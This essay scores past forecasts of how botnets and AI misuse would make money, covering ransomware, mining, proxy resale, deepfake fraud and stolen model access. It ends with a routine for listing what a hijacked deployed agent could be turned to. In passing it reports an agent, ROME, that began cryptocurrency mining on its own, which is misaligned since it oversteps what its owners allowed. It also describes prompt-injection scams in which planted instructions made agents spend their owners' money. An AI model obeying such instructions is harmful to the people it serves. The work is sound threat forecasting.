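Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) began *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* by asking what someone could do with a million captured computers. In July 2001, Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine), had reached most of the web servers vulnerable to it within about a day. They calculated that a better-designed worm could do the same in under thirty seconds. They also argued that a slower worm, hidden in file-sharing traffic, could capture about nine million computers in a month.

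Staniford and colleagues described three things the attacker could do. He could flood websites and the internet's own infrastructure with traffic. He could read whatever was on the machines, including passwords, card numbers and old email. And he could spread confusion by altering that information or sending false messages from people's own computers. The researchers thought the damage could matter in a war or a terrorist campaign.

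The forecast included flooding websites and stealing card numbers, but nobody in it makes any money. Both became businesses, so it deserves half credit for each. It did not mention spam, and a year later the Sobig worm was installing spam relays.

Their slides for *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) add one more use, cracking cryptographic keys. This involves trying enormous numbers of possibilities until one works, much as Bitcoin mining does. So the researchers had noticed that captured processors could be pooled for guessing nine years before the first known mining malware. They had no buyer for the guesses, and it is hard to see who would have bought them in 2002.

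Staniford and colleagues also correctly expected worms that could accept new modules after release, so that the author could change what the infected machines did. They had not yet seen a worm do this securely through its own network. ZeroAccess's operators later changed their business this way, but Staniford and colleagues saw the flexibility mainly as a way to keep a worm spreading. They proposed a public centre to fight worms, and one of its six jobs was to anticipate new ways for worms to spread, but none was to anticipate new ways to make money from them.

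### What worms carry, and why

The following year, the same three researchers and a fourth did much better. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) sorted worms by what they carried and by their creators' motives. Two of the eight motives, commercial advantage and criminal gain, were about money. The others ranged from curiosity and pride to terrorism.

Much of this was description. Sobig had already turned infected machines into spam relays and into web proxies that hid illegal sites, and Weaver and colleagues wrote that most of the payloads on their list had appeared in real worms. But they also wrote about several that worms might carry in future:

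- A worm could search its victims' computers for card numbers, which criminals were already collecting in other ways.
- Attackers could threaten to knock a large online business offline unless it paid, or a competitor could do it to keep customers away.
- A worm could sell remote access to particular victims. Stuart Schechter and Michael Smith had proposed this idea at the same workshop.
- A worm could encrypt its victims' data for extortion, an idea that Adam Young and Moti Yung had published in 1996.
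- Someone could cause an economic disaster with a worm and profit from the effect on financial markets.

The first four became businesses. In August 2004, ten months after the paper appeared, US prosecutors indicted Jay Echouafni in a case involving paid attacks on a competitor's website. The pay-per-install trade began around 2005, although its customers bought infected machines by the thousand instead of choosing particular victims. Ransom for encrypted files took longer, but by 2012 it was common enough for Krebs to add it to his chart of criminal uses.

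The fifth prediction does not seem to have come true. After 23 years, the botnet record contains no case of someone crashing an economy with a worm and trading on the result. Weaver and colleagues also left out click fraud and mining. They partly predicted proxies, describing infected machines that relay web traffic but not customers who pay for the connection itself.

### Lists of what botnets were already doing

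The Honeynet Project (2005), a volunteer group that studies attackers by letting them break into decoy computers, used three decoys to get inside botnets. It then watched more than a hundred botnets over several months. From this data it listed ten uses for botnets, including flooding websites, sending spam, recording what people typed and stealing identities.

Two of the ten were early sightings, the commercial attack in the Echouafni case and the use of bots to click on Google advertisements. In March 2005 the group called the second "relatively uncommon, but not a bad idea from an attacker's perspective". That was about a year before the Clickbot.A botnet, so botnet click fraud is a little older than Clickbot.A suggests.

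The Honeynet Project's one clear forecast was that using bots to rig online polls and games might become more important. It had already seen this happen, and each bot's vote looked like a real person's because it came from a separate address. No study of botnet income has found a significant business in rigged polls, so the forecast counts as a miss, though a narrow one. The project was right that bots could profit by passing as many different people, but the buyers who later paid for this wanted fake likes, followers and views.

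It missed ransom and mining. It described bots that could relay other people's traffic, but the group saw spammers using them and nobody renting them out. The group did acknowledge that there were surely many uses it had yet to discover.

Securelist's *The economics of Botnets*, which the security company Kaspersky published in 2009, is a description from start to finish. It gives estimates of what criminals earned in 2008:

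| Activity | Estimated income in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Spam | About $780 million |
| Click fraud by botnets | $33 million |
| Flooding websites, not counting blackmail | About $20 million |

It also gives prices for stolen data, hosting for fake websites, links that push a site up the search results, and installations, which cost $3 per thousand in China and $120 per thousand in the United States. These figures vary in quality. The click fraud estimate, for example, is calculated from another company's guess at how many clicks were fake. A forecaster using the list would also have found no mention of mining, ransom or the sale of proxy connections.

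Mining malware was still two years away, but criminals were already selling proxies. Krebs on Security (2011) describes underground shops that rented out hacked PCs to customers who wanted to hide their location, and Krebs noted that he had written about such services in 2008, three years before the TDSS case. Kaspersky's list was therefore incomplete even as a description of existing uses.

Krebs included proxies in *The Scrap Value of a Hacked PC*, a chart he published in May 2009 to persuade people who thought their computers weren't worth hacking. The chart grouped the uses under headings such as web hosting, email attacks, stolen accounts and virtual goods from online games. The only entry about the processor was using it to help solve CAPTCHAs, which gets half credit as a forecast of cryptocurrency mining. Krebs knew that criminals could use the processor, but Bitcoin was a few months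 old and mining it could not yet have earned them much.

He called the list incomplete and asked readers for additions. He updated it in *The Scrap Value of a Hacked PC, Revisited* (Krebs on Security, 2012), adding ransomware and the hijacking of people's reputations on social networks, and readers again suggested more. One suggested using hacked PCs as proxies, as servers for controlling malware and as storage for stolen files, and remarked that there were plenty of uses for the processing power. Another suggested espionage, and a third suggested stealing Bitcoin wallets.

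Nobody suggested mining, although mining malware had already existed for 16 months. The reader who mentioned wallets had thought of stealing Bitcoin from a computer but not of using the computer to make it. This was a failure of observation rather than forecasting, and it shows that even a list drawn up by a well-informed journalist and expert readers can miss a business that is already running.

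Krebs's general rule has held up better than his chart. He wrote that if any part of a hacked computer had value and could be resold, someone in the criminal underground was selling a way to profit from it, and that he had found no exception. Anyone who applied this rule to the processor would have looked for buyers of processing power.

### The botnet scores

The table covers eight established paths. It has no column for Krebs's 2012 chart because all eight were established by then. None of the lists predicted bandwidth-sharing rewards or traffic-exchange credits, which are sighted paths from 2021 and 2024. Both are closely related to proxy resale and click fraud, so counting them as separate misses would be harsh.

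| Path | Staniford and colleagues, 2002 | Weaver and colleagues, 2003 | Honeynet Project, 2005 | Securelist, 2009 | Krebs, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending spam | Missed | – | – | – | – |
| Stealing passwords and card numbers | Half | Foreseen | – | – | – |
| Attacking websites for ransom or hire | Half | Foreseen | Early | – | – |
| Selling infected machines | Missed | Foreseen | Half | – | – |
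| Click fraud | Missed | Missed | Early | – | – |
| Selling proxy connections | Missed | Half | Half | – | – |
| Ransom for encrypted files | Missed | Foreseen | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Mining | Half | Missed | Missed | Missed | Half |
| Foreseen or early, out of those still open | 0 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Individually, the texts did badly. The authors had 25 chances to name a path before it was established and took six. Together the texts did better, because five of the eight paths were named in time by at least one author.

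The three businesses that nobody named were spam, proxies and mining. Only Staniford and colleagues wrote early enough to have predicted spam, so only they missed it. Missing proxies and mining is more telling, because at least three lists came out before each was established. Each also appears to have brought in tens of millions of dollars.

### Forecasts of AI misuse

In February 2018, 26 authors from universities, OpenAI and several research organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that people would invent malicious uses they had not foreseen. It is still fair to score the scenarios, because the report's stated aim was to forecast and prevent misuse.

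Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper by replacing skilled labour. Their main example was spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for one person. This takes research and care, so criminals had mostly reserved it for valuable targets, but the authors expected AI to let them do it to everyone. They also foresaw criminals cloning people's voices, eventually posing as someone else on a video call, and using AI to negotiate with ransomware victims. They predicted that AI would pick targets, avoid detection and respond to defenders. In 2018 there was no public evidence of any attack that used AI.

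University College London (UCL) held a similar exercise in February 2019, inviting 31 people from universities, business, the police and other public bodies to a two-day workshop. According to UCL's announcement of the results, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), the exercise identified 20 ways AI could help criminals over the next 15 years. The final ratings covered 18 categories.

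Small groups rated each crime for the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. The organisers then combined the four ratings:

severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping it) and (harm + profit)

Taking the smaller number means a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to work and damaging. Fake audio and video ranked first. The top group also included driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

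In this exercise, "profit" meant achieving whatever the criminal wanted, which could be terror or damage to someone's reputation. Attacks with driverless vehicles therefore rated as moderately profitable even though nobody would earn anything from them, so forecasters of monetization need to interpret the profit ratings carefully.

### What criminals did with AI

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best early check on both forecasts. The researchers, half of them at Google DeepMind, collected 191 cases of misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024 and classified the tactics and goals. Their taxonomy describes what people had already done, so it is mainly useful as evidence about outcomes. Because the cases come from news stories, they overrepresent striking misuse, such as impersonating a president, and underrepresent ordinary misuse,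 such as slightly better scam emails.

Impersonation was the most common tactic, accounting for 22 of the 45 entries in which the goal was a scam or fraud. In one case, a finance worker sent $25 million to criminals who had used AI to pose as several of his colleagues on a video call. Brundage and colleagues had described almost exactly this. The case came about a year after their five-year window ended, which is a small error for a forecast of this kind. The UCL panel had ranked the same crime first.

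Both groups also foresaw hacking by AI, which took longer to appear. By 2026 several criminals were directing agents that broke into computers for them. There is still little evidence that this earns them money, so it remains a sighted path. Personalised scam messages are also a sighted path. Marchal and colleagues found some, but only two of the fraud entries fell under targeting and personalisation. The real number is probably much higher, because companies that receive such messages often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote them.

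The forecasters were worse at anticipating people who sell what AI produces. Making money from products and services was the goal in about a fifth of the entries, slightly more than fraud. Much of this was content farming, the use of AI to mass-produce cheap articles, books and advertisements. Others sold sexual images of real people without their consent, or charged to "undress" people in photographs. Neither business appears among the scenarios in the 2018 report.

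The UCL panel came closer to predicting content farming. It listed AI-written fake reviews and forged art or music, but put both in the lowest group, with forgery last of all. It also rated fake news low for profit because it thought making money from it would be difficult. People fill websites with AI-written articles because advertisers pay for the visitors and the articles cost almost nothing to write. The ranking would have misled anyone who used it to predict what criminals and opportunists would do first, though the panel may have been right that such content does less harm than a terrorist attack.

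Some predictions had not come true by the spring of 2024. Brundage and colleagues had described criminals copying a company's model by questioning it repeatedly, and corrupting the data that consumer models learn from. Marchal and colleagues found one case of copying, which was a research demonstration, and one case of data poisoning outside research, which was a tool that artists used to protect their work from being copied. Both predictions therefore failed, at least for the five years that the Brundage report covered. The UCL panel looked ahead to the mid-2030s, so it is too early to judge its more dramatic ideas, such as burglar robots and weaponised driverless cars.

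### Did anyone foresee stolen model access or hijacked agents?

None of the three AI texts mentions the resale of access to someone else's model, whether as a scenario in the 2018 report, a category from the UCL panel or a tactic in Marchal and colleagues' taxonomy. That taxonomy came out in June 2024, a month after Sysdig described LLMjacking, but its cases end in March.

Marchal and colleagues did record a sign of the demand. One of the only two real attacks on AI systems in their collection involved altering a model so that people could generate uncensored content. A few months later, strangers used a stolen key that Permiso had planted to run what appeared to be a sexual role-play service. A reader of the news in early 2024 could have seen that people wanted models without restrictions, but would still have had to infer that a thief could sell them access to someone else's model.

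Forecasters came closer to foreseeing hijacked agents. In one of the 2018 scenarios, criminals steal an administrator's password for a security robot, and the report predicts that someone will soon buy the password and take control of the robot. The scenario includes an AI system working for its owner, an outsider who takes it over and a market for access. But the buyer wants the robot for an attack, and the report doesn't cover how he could profit from it. In another scenario, an assassin kills a minister with a cleaning robot, but he bought it in a shop rather than hijacking someone else's.

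The UCL panel foresaw a complete way to profit from corrupted AI, but not quite the kind of agent that criminals would exploit. In its example, a criminal corrupts the training data of an automated investment adviser. The adviser then makes bad recommendations, prices move, and the criminal, who expected this, profits from the trades. This resembles the scam of 2026, in which an add-on contained instructions for agents to spend their owners' money on worthless tokens. In both cases, a criminal steers other people's AI towards purchases that benefit him. The panel rated its crime as difficult to achieve, but it had imagined corrupting training data, which is hard to do, whereas the scammers of 2026 only wrote instructions.

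Marchal and colleagues found 11 cases of prompt injection (manipulating a model through the text it reads), all of them research or testing. The first known attempt to profit by taking over deployed agents came in August 2025, with the tampered versions of Nx.

All three texts therefore get half credit for hijacked agents. ROME, the agent that began mining by itself, was outside their scope, because Brundage and colleagues and Marchal and colleagues considered only deliberate misuse by people, and the UCL panel considered only crimes.

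| Path | Status | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | UCL exercise, 2020 | Marchal and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams with cloned voices and faces | Established | Foreseen | Foreseen | – |
| Cheap content in bulk | Established | Missed | Half | – |
| Selling sexual images of real people | Established | Missed | Missed | – |
| Reselling access to others' models | Probably established | Missed | Missed | Missed |
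| Personalised scam messages | Sighted | Foreseen | Foreseen | Early |
| Criminals' own hacking agents | Sighted | Foreseen | Foreseen | Half |
| Taking over someone else's agent | Sighted | Half | Half | Half |
| Foreseen or early, established paths only | | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 1 |

If the sighted paths counted too, the 2018 report and the UCL panel would each score three out of seven. Keeping the sighted paths separate matters because nobody yet knows whether hacking agents will bring in much money, and a forecaster shouldn't get full credit for predicting a business that may never develop.

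### Do forecasters systematically miss monetization paths?

The record doesn't support this. Across both tables, authors named an established path in time on eight of 34 occasions, or about a quarter. If half credits count as hits, the share is 47%. A single list is therefore likely to miss most of what comes next. The lists did better together, since six of the 12 established paths were named in time by at least one author.

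Even these figures are uncertain. If the 12 paths were a random sample, a result of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 25% and 75%, but the sample is far from random. It includes only paths that somebody documented, and the texts are well-known ones that survived and were easy to find. The forecasts are also not independent, because the same three people wrote the 2002 paper and helped write the 2003 one, and the UCL organisers had read the 2018 report.

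Removing the paper by Weaver and colleagues also cuts the number of established paths that anyone named in time from six to three. Forecasters could have seemed hopeless to someone who picked a different worm paper from 2003, or rather good to someone who found a second paper as strong.

Any percentage also depends partly on how finely the person who drew up the rows divided the paths, because there is no natural unit for counting ways to make money. Treating Bitcoin and Monero mining as separate paths would add a miss, and so would separating blackmail from attacks for hire if the forecaster had thought of only one of them.

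Forecasters usually recognised older crimes in a new setting, such as theft, extortion and impersonation. They mostly failed to foresee businesses that sell the captured resource itself. They missed the sale of processor time, household internet connections and companies' paid access to models, though Weaver and colleagues did foresee the sale of infected machines. Three misses and one hit suggest where a forecaster should look harder, but they are too few to establish a bias.

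A proper test would collect every list published in a given period, good or bad, before looking at the outcomes. People who didn't know the authors would then mark the lists against a fixed set of paths and count every failed prediction. These nine texts contain only four failed predictions, but that makes the forecasts look better than they were, because most of the lists describe things that were already happening and so could hardly turn out to be wrong.

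## Why forecasts miss some uses and predict others that never pay

The forecasters who listed uses for captured computers missed spam, proxies and mining, and a few of the uses they predicted never earned anyone money. Reasons for these errors are easy to think of afterwards, but a reason is useful only if it fits the cases it is supposed to explain and if forecasters who avoided that mistake did better.

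### Starting from what malware already does

Studying existing malware shows the uses its writers have already thought of. The Honeynet Project's 2005 list and Securelist's 2009 list recorded what botnets were doing, and neither mentioned cryptocurrency mining. Staniford and colleagues, and later Krebs, came closest to foreseeing it because they started with what the machines could offer, which led them to consider the processor.

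That is mild evidence for starting with the machine, since it rests on five texts and two half credits. Ransom is evidence against that approach. Krebs left it out of his 2009 chart, although criminals had been demanding money for encrypted files for years. His rule, as Krebs on Security stated it in 2012, covers anything that "has value and can be resold". A family's photographs have value, but only the family would pay for them, and only after a criminal has taken them away. A forecaster who lists what strangers would buy will miss what owners would pay to get back.

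### Extortion without a way to collect

Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, is the best-documented case of a technique that existed before it became a business. In 1989 a program that claimed to assess users' risk of AIDS scrambled their file names after 90 restarts and demanded a licence fee. The scheme failed technically because the program contained the key to unscramble the names, which anyone who examined the code could extract.

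*Cryptovirology* (Young and Yung, 1996) showed how to fix this flaw. In public-key cryptography, one key locks data and a different key unlocks it. A virus that carries only the locking key can encrypt a victim's files while its author keeps the other key, so studying the virus does not reveal the key needed to unlock them. Young and Yung's virus also created a separate secret for each machine, so that a victim who paid could not unlock other victims' files. They built a working version for the Macintosh and kept it contained.

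Young and Yung (2017) explain in a later article that they started with the film *Alien*, not with the aim of making money. They had been thinking about the creature that clamps onto a victim's face and cannot be removed without killing him, and they wanted to know whether a virus could be equally dangerous to remove. They concluded that a virus probably couldn't, but that its author could make the victim depend on him.

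This may be why they wrote so little about collecting the money. In their main scenario, the virus displays its writer's phone number, the victim calls, and the virus writer asks for "a suitable ransom". Young and Yung did not explain how he could receive the ransom without the police tracing it to him. They had considered how to keep messages anonymous, by having the victim post them in encrypted form on a public bulletin board. They also described a version in which the victim hands over a confidential file instead of money, which avoids the problem because a file can be sent the same way as a message.

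In a separate passage, Young and Yung wrote that if electronic money came into use, a virus could find it on a victim's computer, encrypt it and hold all of it until the victim handed over half. They cited *On blind signatures and perfect crimes*, a 1992 paper in which von Solms and Naccache had already worried about anonymous payment. It considered a proposed system that would let authorities check that a payment was valid without linking it to a person. Extortion by encryption and anonymous payment, the two parts of the later ransomware business, were therefore both in print by 1996, but Young and Yung's main extortion scenario still ended with a phone call.

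Criminals tried several ways of collecting over the following years:

- In 2005 a program called GPCode encrypted documents and asked for $100 to $200 through e-gold, an online payment service.
- Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* calls 2007 to 2010 the golden years of "blockers", which locked people out of their computers without the cryptography that Young and Yung had described.
- Around 2012 a program called Reveton displayed a fake police notice and demanded a "fine" in prepaid vouchers.
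- In September 2013 CryptoLocker combined public-key encryption with payment in bitcoin or vouchers.

In 2017, Young and Yung cited an estimate of $1 billion a year for the whole ransomware industry, though they did not explain where it came from. One Hollywood hospital paid $17,000 in bitcoin.

It is broadly true, as commonly claimed, that ransomware became a large business only once victims could pay in cryptocurrency, but criminals were collecting ransoms before then, and GPCode's operators could do so electronically eight years before CryptoLocker. Distribution and targets also changed. CryptoLocker's operators spread it partly through an existing botnet, Gameover ZeuS, and criminals later found that hospitals and other organisations would pay far more than households. No data separates these effects. Cryptocurrency probably mattered most for large ransoms, because a hospital is unlikely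 to pay $17,000 in vouchers.

Young and Yung identified a sound path to profit, but their forecast was early because the payment system was missing. Over the years, they met people who insisted that no victim would ever pay and others who thought the attack offered no advantage over wiping the disk. A reviewer said their 2004 book was of "little practical use" to people who studied malware seriously. If the reviewer had confidently predicted that extortion by encryption would not be a major business by 2009, the prediction would have been correct.

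The gap also affected Young and Yung's advice. They rightly recommended backups, and they presented control over access to cryptographic tools as perhaps the main lesson. If they had thought more about how the money would move, they might also have recommended watching payment services, where spammers turned out to be vulnerable.

### Taking today's prices as fixed

Anyone who judged mining in early 2014 by a captured processor's shrinking Bitcoin income would have dismissed it, even though some botnets had already switched to Litecoin and Monero launched that year. Huang and the other Bitcoin researchers made the opposite mistake by assuming that Bitcoin mining would keep earning more than it cost to run a miner.

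Assuming that prices stay fixed explains why forecasters dismissed some paths to profit too soon and kept faith in others too long. It doesn't explain why they never thought of some paths at all. Nobody listed mining in 2009, for example, but Bitcoin had no price to project yet.

The same error is now possible with labour. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) compared a conventional scanning tool with language models at finding passwords and similar secrets in half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a standard research collection. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest suitable models cost roughly $60 to $100, but the models found about twice as many passwords with far fewer false alarms. On these figures, the models are worth using if a password is worth more than 40 cents.

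Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of the attacks they tested were still too expensive to use widely, but noted that a small model available at the time did the job more accurately than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. Models have become cheaper since. A forecaster who rules out a use because the model costs too much should therefore record the price at which that use would become profitable.

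### Overlooking buyers who aren't criminals

In 2015 Thomas and colleagues wrote that the services criminals sell each other, including proxies, have "no credible non-criminal applications". But by 2019 companies were openly selling proxies to customers that included firms comparing prices.

The Honeynet Project and Weaver and colleagues had seen criminals relaying traffic through infected machines, but their lists left out paying customers of any kind. The first proxy shops seem to have served mostly people with something to hide, so overlooking legitimate buyers doesn't explain the omission. That oversight would have led a forecaster to underestimate how large the market could become, since fraudsters alone need fewer connections than fraudsters and data collectors together.

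The AI forecasts fit this explanation better. Brundage and colleagues concentrated on attackers and victims, and they missed content farming and the sale of sexual images of real people. Both make money from advertisers or ordinary consumers, and the seller doesn't have to defraud anyone. Thomas and colleagues had described a similar trade. They note that in 2012 YouTube removed more than two billion views from music videos controlled by Sony and Universal. Performers or their promoters might pay for that kind of popularity.

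### Attending to disasters

Staniford and colleagues devoted much of their 2002 paper to very fast worms, such as one that could spread in thirty seconds. In slides for the 2007 Black Hat security conference, a speaker described work on such worms as "extremely good academic papers, but never incarnated". The speaker also mocked analysts who predicted that each year's threats would be faster and more destructive, and asked where the worms had gone.

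A worm that spreads in thirty seconds would be an impressive weapon but a poor investment, because it would attract every defender's attention at once. Aisuru's record-breaking attacks had the same drawback. The one forecast by Weaver and colleagues that clearly failed, a worm that causes an economic disaster for profit, was also their most dramatic.

Still, attention to disaster probably didn't cause many of the misses. Staniford and colleagues were asking how much damage a worm could do, which is a reasonable question but a different one from what people would pay for. The UCL panel ranked fake audio and video as the gravest crime, and criminals did make a lot of money from it. The panel also considered how profitable AI-written fake news would be, but its rating was too low.

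### Most possible attacks don't pay

All these causes concern uses that forecasters left out. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines the opposite problem, attacks that seem possible but rarely happen. It cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates at the time put the share of users whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5%. If attackers exploited every weakness, nearly everyone would have been robbed.

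Their explanation is that two billion people cannot each have an attacker who looks for the weakest point in their defences. A criminal who wants money sends the same attack to a great many people and earns the average result. His expected profit is:

expected profit = (1 − S) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C

S is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud. Each p is the chance that a particular person falls for the attack, G is what the criminal would get from that person, and C is the cost of attacking all n people. C includes the failed attacks because the criminal can't identify the easy victims beforehand.

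Their example is a bank customer who uses her dog's name as a password. If she has $100 in the account, it looks easy for a criminal to steal. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and a program could find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The criminal then gets into one account for every million people he attacks, which earns him a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. The attack is also easy to copy. If 100 criminals try it, they all end up in the same few accounts, and the average return drops to a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

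Criminals may also ignore an attack that works because another is easier. Researchers had shown how to defeat the PIN check on European payment cards, but shops in Europe also accepted American cards, which had no such protection. Criminals therefore had little reason to use the PIN attack.

Attackers could avoid the waste by choosing better targets, but choosing well is hard. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes attacks such as spam, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from attacks that take work on each victim. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) shows how accurately a criminal must pick targets for the second kind. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts, he must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone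 else. The equivalent figure for the test used in breast cancer screening, which has decades of data behind it, is about 14.5.

A successful break-in does not by itself produce income. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief who empties an account needs a "money mule", a person who receives the money and sends it on by an irreversible method. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley argues that bank password thieves are limited more by recruiting mules than by stealing passwords.

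### What this means for long lists of misuse

A scenario on a list of AI crimes usually describes a success and leaves out the thousands of attempts whose cost that success would have to cover. If Florêncio and Herley are right, most entries on any long list will never become a business, even if all are technically possible, so a longer list is not evidence of greater danger.

Thomas and colleagues write that people in the criminal economy constantly propose, launch and test new business ideas, and that most of them fail. The ideas that earn a lot, such as fake antivirus software and ransomware, attract competitors and become standard products. As an example of an experiment, they cite reselling plagiarised term papers, which several groups were trying in 2015. They give no count, so "most" is the judgement of experienced researchers and can't be used as a failure rate.

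Florêncio and Herley deliberately exclude cases in which the criminal gains without the victim losing much, such as using someone's computer to send spam. This leaves out most of the ways botnets make money, including proxies and, more or less, mining. Their argument is strongest for theft from individual accounts. It is weaker for the resale of a machine's connection, because every captured machine has something to sell and the operator doesn't need to find the good ones.

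Their approach can also repeat the error of treating costs as fixed. Florêncio and Herley judged that criminals could not profit by trying stolen Facebook passwords on bank accounts. They assumed that 1% of users had the same password at both and that 1% had a bank username that a program could work out, so a thousand stolen accounts would give access to a tenth of a bank account on average. Where a service uses an email address as the username, only the first assumption matters, and the same thousand accounts give access to ten. In 2012, according to Krebs on Security, one seller was offering dozens of tools that checked whether logins worked at shops and services such as Amazon, eBay and PayPal. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues treated trying leaked passwords on other services as a routine mass attack. Neither source reports what anyone earned this way, but people clearly found it worth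 doing.

Herley also undervalued ransomware in his 2014 article. He ranked bank passwords as the best asset a criminal could take from a consumer and gave ransomware one sentence, calling it "another possible strategy" that worked best on people without good backups. But he was writing about consumers, and the large ransoms came from organisations.

AI agents could weaken the argument further. According to Carlini and colleagues, criminals have used infected machines in crude, uniform ways because they could put little effort into each one, not because they lacked imagination. A model that examines each victim at low cost would loosen that limit. Florêncio and Herley also found that a weakness is safe when few people share it, since an attack on it fails against almost everyone. Because so many deployed agents share a few models, one successful manipulation might work on many of them until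 a developer corrected it.

### Hindsight and missing records

Successful schemes are better documented than failed ones because they leave victims, court cases and studies, while a failed idea may leave only an advertisement on a forum, or nothing. The term-paper schemes, for example, are mentioned only in brackets in one survey, and nobody appears to have written up how they ended. This makes past forecasters look less imaginative than they were, because the uses they might be blamed for missing are all ones that succeeded. It also makes any list of uses drawn from the record look like a list of profitable ones.

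The record also omits some successes. Thomas and colleagues warn that researchers see little of criminals who avoid forums or run every part of a scheme themselves. Labovitz and Nazario say in *Bots, DDoS and Ground Truth* that most attacks on internet infrastructure go unreported, and that fewer than 5% of surveyed internet providers had reported one.

Estimates of losses tend to be too high. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley point out that if one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, the estimate for the whole United States rises by $10 billion. In a 2006 government survey of identity theft with about 5,000 respondents, the analysts threw out two answers that would have tripled the total. People can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report less than zero, so these errors don't cancel out. A forecaster who uses survey totals to choose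 which paths to worry about may be relying on one or two people's answers.

Old forecasts also look better in hindsight. In their 2017 article, Young and Yung say that their first paper, from 1996, proposed that attackers could extort electronic money, and that "This is what happens today using bitcoin." Kaspersky's history says they expected victims to have to pay in electronic money. The 1996 paper supports Young and Yung's claim only for a victim who keeps electronic money on the infected computer, and it doesn't support Kaspersky's. The paper also described a virus that would divide its key among many machines and toss a coin to help decide whether earlier victims got their files back. It is hard to see how anyone could have charged for that, so histories of ransomware have little reason to mention it.

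### How well the causes hold up

Five explanations are a lot for about a dozen paths, especially since people proposed them already knowing the outcomes. The best-supported explanation is that forecasters foresaw the technique but not how anyone would get paid for using it, because the original texts show what was missing and later events show what filled the gap. Even for this explanation, the evidence concerns only the delay and the scale.

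| Proposed cause | Case in its favour | Case against | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing what malware does and not what the machine has | Only the texts that began with the machines reached the processor | Ransom, because the files are worth little to anyone but their owner | Weak support |
| Seeing the technique but not the payment | Extortion by encryption, 1996 to 2013 | GPCode's operators could already collect electronically in 2005 | Good support for late arrival and small scale |
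| Taking prices as fixed | Mining after Bitcoin; reused passwords | Nobody listed mining in 2009, when it had no price | Good support for paths dismissed or trusted wrongly |
| Overlooking legitimate buyers | AI-written articles for advertising money | Early proxy shops, which mostly served people hiding something | Some support, mainly in the AI forecasts |
| Attending to the gravest harms | Very fast worms | Fake audio and video, which ranked first and paid | Conjecture |

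## Listing the uses a deployed agent could be turned to

Forecasters can avoid two of the errors in the old forecasts by starting with what the machine has and asking early who would pay and how. They can apply these two steps as a short routine to any deployed agent. The routine produces a list of candidate uses, without probabilities or estimates of income.

### From assets to buyers

1. List everything the agent has or can do that an outsider might want. This includes common resources such as a model budget, things only the owner has, such as customer records, and the permissions that let the agent act in the owner's name.
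2. Next to each asset, write the kinds of buyer who already pay for something like it. Legitimate companies count, and so does the owner, who may pay to get files back or to keep them private.
3. For each buyer, write down what he uses now. He will switch only if the agent offers something cheaper, better or safer.
4. Strike out assets that have no buyer and buyers who have a better substitute, and note the reason. If the reason is a price, note the price that would change the answer.

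Most eliminations happen at the third step. Many technically possible uses of an agent will fail there, as the attack on European card PINs did. The routine doesn't consider how an outsider might gain control, because developers fix particular weaknesses while the agent keeps its access to things like a mailbox.

The forecaster repeats the steps whenever the agent gains a tool or permission, because each one expands what the agent can do. The forecaster also rechecks the struck-out entries from time to time, in case a buyer has appeared for one of them.

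### A home PC in 2005

One way to test these steps is to ask whether someone following them in 2005, with only that year's news, would have arrived at proxy resale and mining, which the lists of the time left out. A home PC then had a broadband connection with its own network address, a processor that sat idle most of the day, some disk space, and its owner's passwords and files.

The network address passes this test easily. OODA Loop (2004), a security news site, summarised a report in the German magazine *c't* that virus writers were selling spammers the addresses of infected PCs. The virus, Randex, could install a proxy that relayed spam, and the magazine's staff managed to buy access to infected machines. Spammers wanted these addresses because their own servers soon ended up on blacklists. The forecaster would then ask who else had trouble because of where their traffic came from. Fraudsters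 and people in hiding were obvious answers, and the first proxy shops seem to have served mostly such customers.

This was the easy half of the test because sales to spammers had already begun, and the forecaster only had to think of other customers. He could not have used the four steps to predict how large the market would become.

The processor was just as visible. eWeek's *The Processor Scavengers* describes how a research project called SETI@home used millions of volunteers' computers to search radio telescope data for signs of alien life. Several start-ups tried to turn the idea into a business. The first to offer owners money was ProcessTree Network, according to distributedcomputing.info's *Past Distributed Computing Projects*. Its only paid project began in January 2001 and paid $12.50 a month per location, and its parent company went out of business that May. The founder of a rival,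 Popular Power, recalled in 2007 on the blog Some Bits that when his company closed in the autumn of 2001 it had about ten competitors, and that the serious ones had all switched from selling the computing power of the public's PCs to selling software to large companies.

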